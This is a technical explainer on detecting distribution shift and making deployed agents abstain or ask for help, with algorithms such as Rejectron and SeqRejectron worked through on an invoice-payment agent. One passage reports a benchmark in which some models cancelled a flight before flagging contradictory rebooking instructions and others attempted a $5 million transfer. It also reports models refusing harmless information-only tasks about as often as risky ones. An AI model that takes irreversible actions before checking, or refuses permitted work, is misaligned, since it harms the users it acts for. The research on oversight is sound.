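The most dependable option is to obtain correct answers for a few cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine these answers with a second model's guesses in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen invoices a month. The second model's guesses put the agent's error rate at 3% on all invoices and 3.5% on the 200, but the reviewers find an error rate of 5% on the 200. The guesses were 1.5 points too low on those invoices, so the method adds 1.5 points to the 3% and estimates an error rate of 4.5% for all invoices. It raises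 an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, however poor the second model is.

If a month had 300 duplicate bills, the 200 checks would include about six of them. If it had only 20 novel invoices, the checks would have a two-in-three chance of including none.

### How many odd invoices it takes

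A single-case test can stop the first novel invoice before the agent pays it, but it relies on very little evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month of 10,000 invoices to at most 1%, the company would need a threshold of about one in a million, and 999,999 calibration invoices to compute it. A stream test can maintain that 1% limit for an unlimited period and combine weaker evidence from several cases. Six invoices in a row with p-values of 0.04 would take the gambler from $1 past $100, although none would trigger a single-case alarm at 0.01.

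Tests on a stream of cases detect a change only after a delay. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports average delays of about 40 to 46 steps, with false-alarm rates of 2–10%, for a system that monitors the filters on AI models.

The delay also depends heavily on how common new cases are. Suppose novel invoices always have p-values of 0.01 or less, and the gambler uses the best possible bet for the true mix of novel and ordinary invoices. If 3% of invoices are novel, the gambler's wealth would typically reach $100 after about 180 invoices, five or six of them novel. If only 0.2% are novel, it would take about 25,000 invoices, or two and a half months, and about 50 of them would be novel.

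## Guarantees that hold for arbitrary new inputs

A novelty test can fail no matter how many routine invoices the company collects, because past invoices may not show whether an unfamiliar one is routine. But the agent doesn't always need to know whether it is. Suppose the true rule for handling invoices is one of several that fit the past data. If all of these rules give the same action for an unfamiliar invoice, the agent can safely take it. Otherwise, it can abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea to give a guarantee that holds for new inputs of any kind, even ones that an adversary has chosen.

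### Errors on new inputs, rejections on old ones

They call the setting PQ learning. $P$ is the distribution of the training data and $Q$ is the distribution of the new inputs, and the two can differ in any way. The learner receives labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. There are two possible answers, such as "pay" and "return". The learner must produce a classifier and a rejection rule for which, with high probability,

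$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{reject } x] + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{accept } x \text{ and answer wrongly}] \le \varepsilon.$$

An example shows why the guarantee limits errors on the new inputs but rejections on the old kind. Suppose an agent should pay an invoice if its amount lies between two limits and return it otherwise, but it doesn't know the limits. In the training data, the payable invoices run from $200 to $700, and the nearest returned invoices are for $100 and $900. The agent can therefore pay anything from $200 to $700, and return anything up to $100 or from $900 upwards. The data don't determine the right answer between $100 and $200 or between $700 and $900. If the agent rejects every invoice in those two gaps, neither paying nor returning it, it makes no errors, whatever the new invoices look like.

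However, if 8,000 of next month's 10,000 invoices fall between $700 and $900, where there were no training invoices, the agent has to reject all 8,000 or guess. No method can guarantee both few errors and few rejections in such a month. A method can still guarantee few rejections among invoices like those in training, because a range that contains none of the many training invoices will contain few new invoices of the same kind.

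The rejection rate on the new inputs exceeds the rate on inputs of the old kind by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This limit can be very loose. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a system learns which mushrooms are edible from pictures of 100 equally common species. The new pictures show ten species equally often, nine of them familiar. The distance is 0.91, but a system that rejects none of the familiar species rejects only 10% of the new pictures.

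The amounts example also shows why the learner needs to see the new inputs. Suppose the company returned every invoice in the training data. The payable range, if there is one, must then fit inside a single gap between two neighbouring amounts, but it could be any gap, and rejecting them all would mean rejecting nearly everything. The agent can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, 50 of the new invoices, and return the rest. It will make at most 50 errors, since the payable range lies in only one gap. If 300 new invoices fall in the gap between $412.10 and $412.20, the agent rejects them because so many in one gap is suspicious, even though each invoice looks ordinary on its own.

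### Rejectron

For more complicated rules, the gaps are harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, finds them by looking for rival classifiers:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no mistakes on the training data.
2. Search for a rival rule that agrees with $h$ on every training case and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2, ignoring the inputs already rejected. Otherwise, stop.

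In the amounts example, $h$ might set the upper limit at $700 and a rival might set it at $899. If many new invoices lie between those amounts, Rejectron rejects that range. If very few do, it can accept them, because $h$ can't make many errors there.

An ordinary training algorithm can do the search in step 2 if it finds the best-fitting rule for any data set. The company gives the algorithm the new inputs, labelled with the opposite of $h$'s answers, and many copies of each training case, labelled with $h$'s answer. Because of the copies, a rule that disagrees with $h$ on any training case makes too many errors to be the best fit.

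Errors are limited because the true rule is a possible rival to $h$. It agrees with $h$ on all the training data, so if $h$ were wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the remaining inputs, the search would have found a rival and continued. Rejections of routine cases are limited because Rejectron never rejects a training case. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and the final rejection rule is fairly simple. A simple rule that rejects none of many training cases is unlikely to reject many fresh cases from the same distribution.

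The Detectron, described earlier, also trains classifiers to disagree on new inputs, but it uses the disagreement to raise an alarm about a whole batch.

### The bound in numbers

The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Payment rules with two limits have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two amounts in every possible way but can't pay the smallest and largest of three amounts and return the middle one. Linear scoring rules with nine variables and an adjustable cut-off have a VC dimension of 10.

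With $n$ training cases and $n$ new inputs, let

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of routine inputs and errs on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of the new ones. For $d = 10$ and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Training cases, and as many new inputs | Routine inputs rejected | Errors on new inputs |
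|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 14 million | 1% | 2% |

The 19.9% limit applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, not just those the agent accepts. An agent that rejected 81,000 of 100,000 new invoices and got the other 19,000 all wrong would still meet it.

The limits are tighter if the company only wants to process the batch it already has. With 100,000 invoices, errors and needless rejections are each at most about 5.9% of the batch. This holds even if an adversary studies the classifier and then replaces any number of the invoices. The company can lower the error limit to 1%, but the limit on needless rejections then rises to about 35%.

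### Which unforeseen invoices the guarantee leaves out

The company must have a large batch of new invoices before it acts on any of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single forged invoice for $5 million, or the first bill from a supplier that charges by the second. Even in a large batch, the agent can get all 20 unplanned invoices wrong without exceeding any limit in the table. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that late rejections can still be useful. For example, a company could run the algorithm every night and try to recover any payments it flags.

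The right answer for each input must also stay the same. The duplicate bills after the supplier takeover break this condition, and a new regulation can break it too.

The condition also excludes ambiguous invoices, such as the bill for 100 boxes, because two invoices with the same recorded fields can need different actions. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the analysis to cases where even the best rule makes some mistakes, but the guarantee is much weaker. If that rule is wrong 1% of the time both before and after the change, Rejectron is guaranteed only to keep errors below about 30% and rejections below about 57%, even with unlimited data. They also proved that, for some classes of rules, no method can get the sum of the error and rejection rates below about 3.5%.

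Finally, the company must choose a class of rules that contains the true one. If the class includes only rules based on the amount, and the right action for a new kind of invoice depends on the bank account, every rival may agree with the agent's wrong answer. The guarantee fails more simply for the invoice from the supplier with frozen assets, because no rule in the class can answer "call the lawyers". A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it has a higher VC dimension and needs more data.

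### Why more data helps slowly

When new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the usual limit on errors shrinks roughly as $d/n$. Rejectron's limits shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving them takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate for every class.

Their proof uses a situation like this one. The old invoices come in 800,000 equally common kinds, and the company should dispute ten of those kinds and pay the rest. The new invoices come from only 2,828 of the kinds, including all ten that should be disputed. A training set of 100,000 old invoices will contain no examples of about 88% of those 2,828 kinds, including about nine of the ten that should be disputed.

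If the agent rejects every unseen kind in that group, it rejects about 0.3% of routine invoices. If it pays them all, it gets about 0.3% of the new invoices wrong. If it disputes them all, it is nearly always wrong. Unlimited unlabelled invoices wouldn't help, because the agent can't learn from them which kinds to dispute.

The unavoidable loss in this example is about a hundredth of the 30% that Rejectron's bound allows for errors and rejections together. The method may therefore do much better in practice than its guarantee, but a company can't rely on that.

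### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues also developed URejectron, which chooses what to reject without using any labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many new ones, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. This works with more than two answers, so it would suit the four-action invoice agent better. However, the search is harder, and URejectron rejects some inputs unnecessarily.

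They tested a simple version on images of eight handwritten letters. This version trains a model to tell new images from training images, and rejects those that the model confidently identifies as new. The training set had 56,000 lowercase letters. Each of two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lowercase letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the second set, it was made up of 3,000 copies of each of eight images, one per letter, that a classifier had got wrong, with a tiny change to one pixel in each copy.

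With a suitable threshold, the method had a low error rate on both test sets and rejected few ordinary letters. The researchers compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns to classify and reject together. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but failed on the near-copies. It fixes its rejection rule before it sees the new images, so an adversary can find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times.

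These groups were easy to find because half of each test set was unusual. The experiment doesn't show that the method could find 20 unusual invoices among 10,000.

### A fixed cost for each abstention

The slow rate comes from limiting rejections on the old distribution separately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) avoids it by returning to Chow's approach, which gives every abstention a fixed penalty. The algorithm chooses abstentions on the new batch to minimize the agent's total penalty for errors and abstentions in the worst case, where the true rule could be any rule that fits the training data.

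Suppose the company returned every past invoice, and each of 10,000 gaps contains one new invoice. Reviewing them all at $25 each would cost $250,000. But the payable range fits in only one gap, so returning them all can lead to at most one $500 mistake. If one gap contains 300 new invoices, returning them could cost $150,000, while reviewing them would cost $7,500.

If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$, the expected cost per new input is at most

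$$\alpha\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

Suppose invoices from a newly bought subsidiary make up 20% of the total. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the limit is 0.0136, or about $6.80 per invoice when an error costs $500. A company that could recognise the subsidiary's invoices and review each of them would already pay an average of $5 per invoice across all invoices. Not knowing which invoices are new adds at most $1.80, the ordinary cost of learning a rule from limited data.

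This limit is much better than Rejectron's, but it rests on the same three conditions. It still fails to protect a small group, because the $1.80 alone allows about 36 errors in 10,000 invoices, and those could include all 20 unplanned ones.

### Faster algorithms

Rejectron and the fixed-cost method both rely on a training algorithm that finds the best-fitting rule for any data set. Finding that rule is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules, so a company would have to use ordinary training methods, which may miss the best rival.

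*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first PQ learners that avoid this problem for linear rules and several other classes. The training inputs must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, but the new inputs can be anything. The algorithm looks for a polynomial in the input features whose average square is far larger on the new inputs than on the training distribution. Where the polynomial is very large, nearly all the inputs are outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and searches again. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a PQ learner for a broader family of training distributions.

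"Efficient" has a theoretical meaning here. For linear rules with imperfect labels, the running time of Goel and colleagues' algorithm is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that power is around 10,000, ignoring constants.

Testable learning with distribution shift lets the learner reject the whole batch instead of individual inputs. Early algorithms could reject a batch over a tiny shift, which would send all 10,000 invoices to the reviewers. Goel and colleagues also produced tolerant versions that accept batches with a moderate shift.

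Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if the training distribution can be anything, a single decision about a batch is no easier to compute than a separate decision about each input. They showed how to turn any efficient batch method into an efficient case-by-case one. If the batch method accepts, the learner uses its classifier. If it rejects, it must have detected some difference between the old and new inputs, which the learner uses to divide the inputs into regions. The learner then runs the method again on each region. It ends up with regions that the method accepts, regions with almost no new inputs, and regions with almost no old ones, and it rejects the inputs in this last group.

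Even batch methods for linear rules are therefore probably slow in the worst case, since a fast one would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues avoided this obstacle for linear rules by letting the learner ask for the right answers to inputs it chooses before it sees the new batch. With this method, reviewers in an accounts department would have to decide what to do with a series of made-up invoices.

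### When an adversary inserts cases into a stream

An agent that pays bills as they arrive can't wait for a batch. Surbhi Goel and co-authors therefore introduced a setting in which cases arrive one at a time. Routine cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The agent acts or abstains on each case and then learns the right answer, but it never learns which cases the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against the agent, but an abstention counts only if the case was routine. The setting still assumes that the true rule is fixed and belongs to a known class, and that each case is a separate decision, unlike the steps in a sequence of actions.

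*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a company that knows the distribution of its routine invoices. The algorithm tracks the rules that its mistakes have not ruled out, and computes a number that measures how much those rules can still disagree about routine invoices. For each new invoice, it works out what this number would become if "pay" were right and if "return" were right. If both results are more than three-quarters of the current number, it abstains. Otherwise, it chooses the answer with the larger result, so a mistake reduces the number by at least a quarter.

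The number starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, where $\beta$ is a setting that the company chooses, and it never falls below 1. After $M$ mistakes, therefore,

$$\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{M}(1+\beta)^d \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad M \le \frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

Over $T$ invoices, the expected number of abstentions on routine ones is at most $2T/\beta$, or two when $\beta = T$. With that setting and $d = 10$, the agent makes at most 320 mistakes in a month of 10,000 invoices, 406 in a year and 486 in ten years.

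Because this limits the number of mistakes rather than their rate, it eventually protects the unplanned invoices too. The agent could get all 240 of a year's unplanned invoices wrong, but over ten years it must abstain or act correctly on at least 1,914 of the 2,400. However, few companies keep the same payment rules for ten years.

If the company doesn't know the distribution of routine invoices, the limits are much weaker. Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (February 2026) that this is unavoidable even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Suppose 10,000 invoices arrive in 100 blocks of 100. Each block has its own 100 kinds of invoice, and the agent should dispute only one kind, which it can't identify from earlier blocks. One block is routine and the adversary inserted the other 99, but the agent can't tell which is which. So each abstention has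 a 1% chance of being on a routine invoice, and each payment of an unfamiliar kind has about a 1% chance of being wrong. Whatever the agent does, it should expect dozens of errors. In general, the number of errors for $T$ invoices grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

The concurrent paper *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) presented the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. The method's mistakes and needless abstentions each grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues later reduced this to $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. With $d = 10$, their limit on mistakes is about 1,800 for 10,000 invoices and 21,500 for a million. If the company knew the distribution, the limit for a million invoices would be 480.

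Both results for an unknown distribution assume that the adversary decides in advance what to insert. A forger who sees which invoices the company pays can adapt later forgeries. Blanchard and colleagues achieve nearly the same growth in $T$ against an adaptive adversary for linear rules and some other structured classes, but it is not known whether this is possible for every class.

The methods for an unknown distribution can also work when the correct answer isn't revealed after an abstention, but only if every mistake is reported. If the algorithm pays a forged invoice and nobody discovers the forgery, it can't learn from the mistake and can pay a similar invoice later.

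## Stopping or asking for help during a sequence of actions

So far, each invoice has been a separate decision, but an agent may need several steps to handle one. Suppose a supplier asks for a $10,000 payment, due today, to be sent to a new bank account. The agent has to cancel the payment scheduled for the old account, enter the new account, send the money and mark the invoice as paid.

Each step affects the later ones. If the agent enters the wrong account, the money will go there even if every other step is correct, and the bank may be unable to recover it. Stopping halfway can also do harm. If the agent stops after cancelling the old payment, the supplier doesn't get paid on time. If it stops after sending the money but before marking the invoice as paid, a clerk may pay the invoice again.

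Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A mistake can also lead to a situation that the training data don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

### Noticing a problem too late

Language models often notice a reason to stop only after they have acted. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the model should complete one but refuse or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should complete, but correctly refused or asked a question on only 59% of the others.

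In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

A better novelty detector would not have prevented most of these failures. In tasks where the problem emerged only partway through, 74% of failures occurred after the model had received the decisive information. The models also refused tasks that would change something about as often (63%) as tasks that only asked for information (62%), although only tasks that change something can do irreversible damage.

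Telling a model that it may quit helps a little, but it comes with no guarantee. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri (2025) explicitly told 12 models to quit when they lacked confidence. Their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

### Selective imitation

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents a method with a guarantee for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the company buys a subsidiary that has its own accounting system. The company has full records of what an experienced clerk saw and did in the old system. For the new system, it has recordings of the clerk's screens but not the keystrokes. The same action can have different consequences in the two systems. For example, cancelling a payment might also erase the supplier's bank details in the new system, but not in the old one.

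The agent learns a policy $\pi$, which chooses an action for each screen, and a rule that sets the step $\tau$ at which it stops. In the old system, it may stop in at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of tasks. In the new system, its expected cost before stopping may exceed the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\tau-1} c_h\Big] - E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\tau-1} c_h\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

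where $c_h$ is the cost of step $h$ and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. An agent that always stops would meet the second requirement and be useless, and one that never stops would meet the first and be unsafe. Rejectron makes the same trade for single decisions, with few rejections on old inputs and few errors on new ones.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every policy that matches the expert's actions at every step of the training records.
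2. Choose one of these as the base policy, which the agent will follow.
3. Choose a few of the others as validators.
4. Before each step, check whether every validator would take the same action as the base policy. Stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose two policies, a base policy and a validator, agree on everything in the old system. When the bank details are blank, the base policy copies the account number from the invoice, while the validator looks it up in the supplier's file. Because they disagree, the agent stops at the blank field without entering anything.

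If the company used every remaining policy as a validator, the agent would always stop before departing from the expert, because the expert's own policy would be one of the validators. But the agent would also stop at almost every step, even in the old system, because some far-fetched policy would disagree with it. With only a few validators, the stopping rule is simple enough that, like Rejectron's, it will rarely trigger on tasks like those in the training records.

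A few validators are enough, by a counting argument much like the one behind conformal prediction. Suppose we draw 21 policies at random from the same distribution and treat one as the expert's and the other 20 as validators. The agent stops too late only if the expert's policy disagrees with the base policy before any validator does. Since all 21 policies are equally likely to be the first to disagree, the chance of this is at most 1 in 21. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some way of drawing validators works this well on average over the recorded tasks, whichever remaining policy is the expert's. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies.

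The recordings from the new system show what the clerk saw rather than what the agent will see, but they are enough because the agent encounters the same situations as the clerk until it first does something different.

### The guarantee and the length of the task

Let $m$ be the number of training records, $n$ the number of recordings from the new system and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. The company chooses a tolerance $\eta$, and a smaller tolerance requires more validators. With $k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta)\rceil$, define

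$$Z = \big(k\lceil 2/\eta\rceil + 1\big)\ln|\Pi| + \ln(5/\delta).$$

If the class contains the expert's policy and no policy in it acts at random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent stops in at most a share $Z/m$ of tasks in the old system. Ignoring a small computational term, its extra cost before stopping in the new system is at most

$$C_{\max}\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

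where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible total cost of a task.

For a class of a million policies, with $\eta = 0.05$ and 100,000 records from each system, we can be 95% confident that the agent stops in at most 3.9% of old-system tasks and that its extra cost is at most 23% of the maximum. With a million records from each system, the limits are 0.4% and 8%. A neural network with 1,000 32-bit parameters can represent so many policies that the bound would be useless with either number of records.

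The number of steps doesn't appear in these formulas. Running Rejectron separately at each step would be simpler, but in a 20-step task, the error allowed at each step would have to be 20 times smaller to keep the total the same. Since the data Rejectron needs grow with the inverse square of the allowed error, this would take 400 times as many records. SeqRejectron avoids this increase by checking only once per task whether the agent stopped in time. Length can still matter indirectly, because a longer task may have a higher maximum cost, and a class with a different rule for every step contains far more policies.

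If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, a single disagreement between policies means little. Goel and colleagues therefore add up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stop the agent when the total exceeds a budget. With random policies, the number of training records needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$ for any method that picks its policy from the class, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SeqRejectron when policies are not random.

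The guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent stops in the new system, and after a large change the agent may stop in nearly every task. The guarantee also requires recordings of the expert in the new conditions, which won't exist for a situation that nobody foresaw. Even with recordings, it limits only the average extra cost.

In experiments with a simplified version, an expert took over whenever the agent stopped. The table shows how much of the gap between the expert's score and that of an agent that never stopped the method closed in the changed environment:

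| Task | Change | Gap closed | Handovers without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (video game) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (video game) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only with the pendulum. In the other four tasks, validators picked at random from the same pool did about as well. The method also closed none of the gap when the walker received a single shove at the start, because the later situations looked like those in training.

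### A half-completed payment

The definition of cost leaves out everything that happens after the agent stops. The agent that stopped at the blank bank details had taken the same steps as the expert until then, so its extra cost is zero. But it had already cancelled the old payment, and the supplier still has not been paid.

Suppose late payment carries an $800 penalty, a review costs $25 and a payment to the wrong account loses the whole $10,000. If no reviewer is free until tomorrow, stopping costs $25 before the cancellation and $825 after it, because the payment will then be late. By Chow's reasoning, the agent should stop if its chance of error is above 0.25% before the cancellation, but only if it is above 8.25% afterwards. With a 5% chance of error, it should ask for help if it hasn't yet cancelled the payment and carry on if it has. SeqRejectron stops at the first disagreement in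 both cases.

Goel and colleagues also analyse a version that measures loss over the whole task, with the expert taking over when the agent stops. For example, if a clerk fills in the blank field at once, the supplier gets paid on time. This version assumes an expert can take over at any moment without penalty. In one variant of the Space Invaders test, handing over late led to a worse score than never handing over.

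Help can also be slow when many agents need it at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but the surge in requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing in the middle of the street, where it isn't safe for a car to wait for an answer.

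A company can reduce the problem by moving checks ahead of the first irreversible step. For example, the agent could enter and verify the new account before it cancels the old payment. This works only for problems that are visible in advance. The blank field appeared because of the cancellation, so an earlier check would not have caught it.

### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

An agent can't safely learn about irreversible actions by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Without help it can only guess, but it can find out by asking a mentor once.

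The model comes from an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers, so a low average risk is not enough. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 0.005%.

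As $T$ grows, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall probabilities of avoiding catastrophe should shrink to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help should also shrink to zero.

To learn anything from past answers, the agent has to be able to apply them to new situations. The researchers assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

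where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the change in safety when the agent is in situation $x$ but follows the mentor's advice for situation $x'$. The closer the two situations are, the smaller this change must be.

Even under this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, spread evenly over 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which satisfies local generalization. With $L = 1$, the average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about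 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it. More generally, for any agent whose questions become rarer over time, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100%.

This example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The researchers rule that out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, the measure of complexity used for Rejectron, and that situations don't cluster too heavily in a few places. (A stricter limit on the class makes the second condition unnecessary.)

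Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's answer. At each step, it draws a policy according to these weights. If the mentor has recommended that policy's action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. Learning the mentor's policy keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the risk of each mistake low. Together, these make the total extra risk of catastrophe approach zero as the number of steps grows.

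The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to do useful work, in environments where each action affects the next situation. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters "Hell" on its first step therefore loses reward on every later step too. The same agent would count as successful under some older measures, because it did as well as possible from then on.

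If situations have $n$ dimensions, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

which is slower than $T$. The proof treats any departure from the path the mentor would have taken as a catastrophe. Such a departure can cost the reward of all the remaining steps, so the total loss is at most about $T$ times the extra risk of catastrophe, which shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

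Unlike a limit on average errors, this approach can prevent a mistake on the first case of a new kind, because the agent asks before it acts. But it only makes the agent about as good as its mentor. If the mentor is a reviewer who catches 30% of duplicate bills, an agent that asks about every duplicate will still pay 70% of them.

### With nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and the reward for acting changes only gradually with distance from them. The agent can therefore experiment near familiar situations, where losses are limited, and abstain farther away.

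An algorithm that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, caution doesn't help the agent learn, because it can only find out whether acting is good or disastrous by risking disaster. It therefore has to abstain every time.

The model depends on abstention always being safe, but it sometimes isn't. After the agent has cancelled the supplier's payment, doing nothing loses $800, and a taxi that stops in an intersection blocks traffic.

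### What "similar" has to mean

Two situations can look alike and still require different actions. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail if distance were measured only by size. A better measure would place the two spots far apart.

The duplicate bill after the supplier takeover has the same recorded fields as a payable invoice, so the distance between the two is zero. Local generalization then requires "pay" to be as safe for the duplicate as the mentor's correct action, "dispute". This is false for every value of $L$. The agent would pay without asking. It would ask only if the distance reflected something that distinguishes the duplicate, such as an earlier payment for the same order.

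The agent needs to compute the distance from its current situation to the nearest one it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or have a full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. The distance has to reflect whatever makes an unforeseen situation dangerous before anyone knows what that is.

Distances based on what an agent has learned can miss changes that matter to its task. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which the goal was to reach a coin that was always at the far right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in different places. When the first agent used its own uncertainty to decide when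 to ask, it mostly ran past the coin and then asked for help at the right-hand wall.

A novelty detector that used the agent's internal representation did better than the uncertainty rules, but no better than asking at random. The researchers then trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper given raw images had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal representation had it ask 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. But raw images barely helped the novelty detector, because the coin takes up so few pixels.

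A company could include more features in the distance measure, such as whether a bank account is new or whether the next step is reversible, even if those features have never mattered before. This makes local generalization more plausible, but each added dimension also makes more situations unfamiliar. Ignoring constants, an agent in the 2025 model needs about 10,000 steps to get down to asking for help on 10% of them when situations have one dimension, and about $10^{22}$ steps when they have ten.

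## Balancing missed novelty against alarm fatigue

An agent that treats more situations as unfamiliar misses fewer new ones, but it also asks for help more often when nothing is wrong. If most of its requests are false alarms, the people who receive them may stop checking them carefully, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. A more sensitive novelty test can therefore let more novel cases through.

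### Twenty novel invoices among ten thousand

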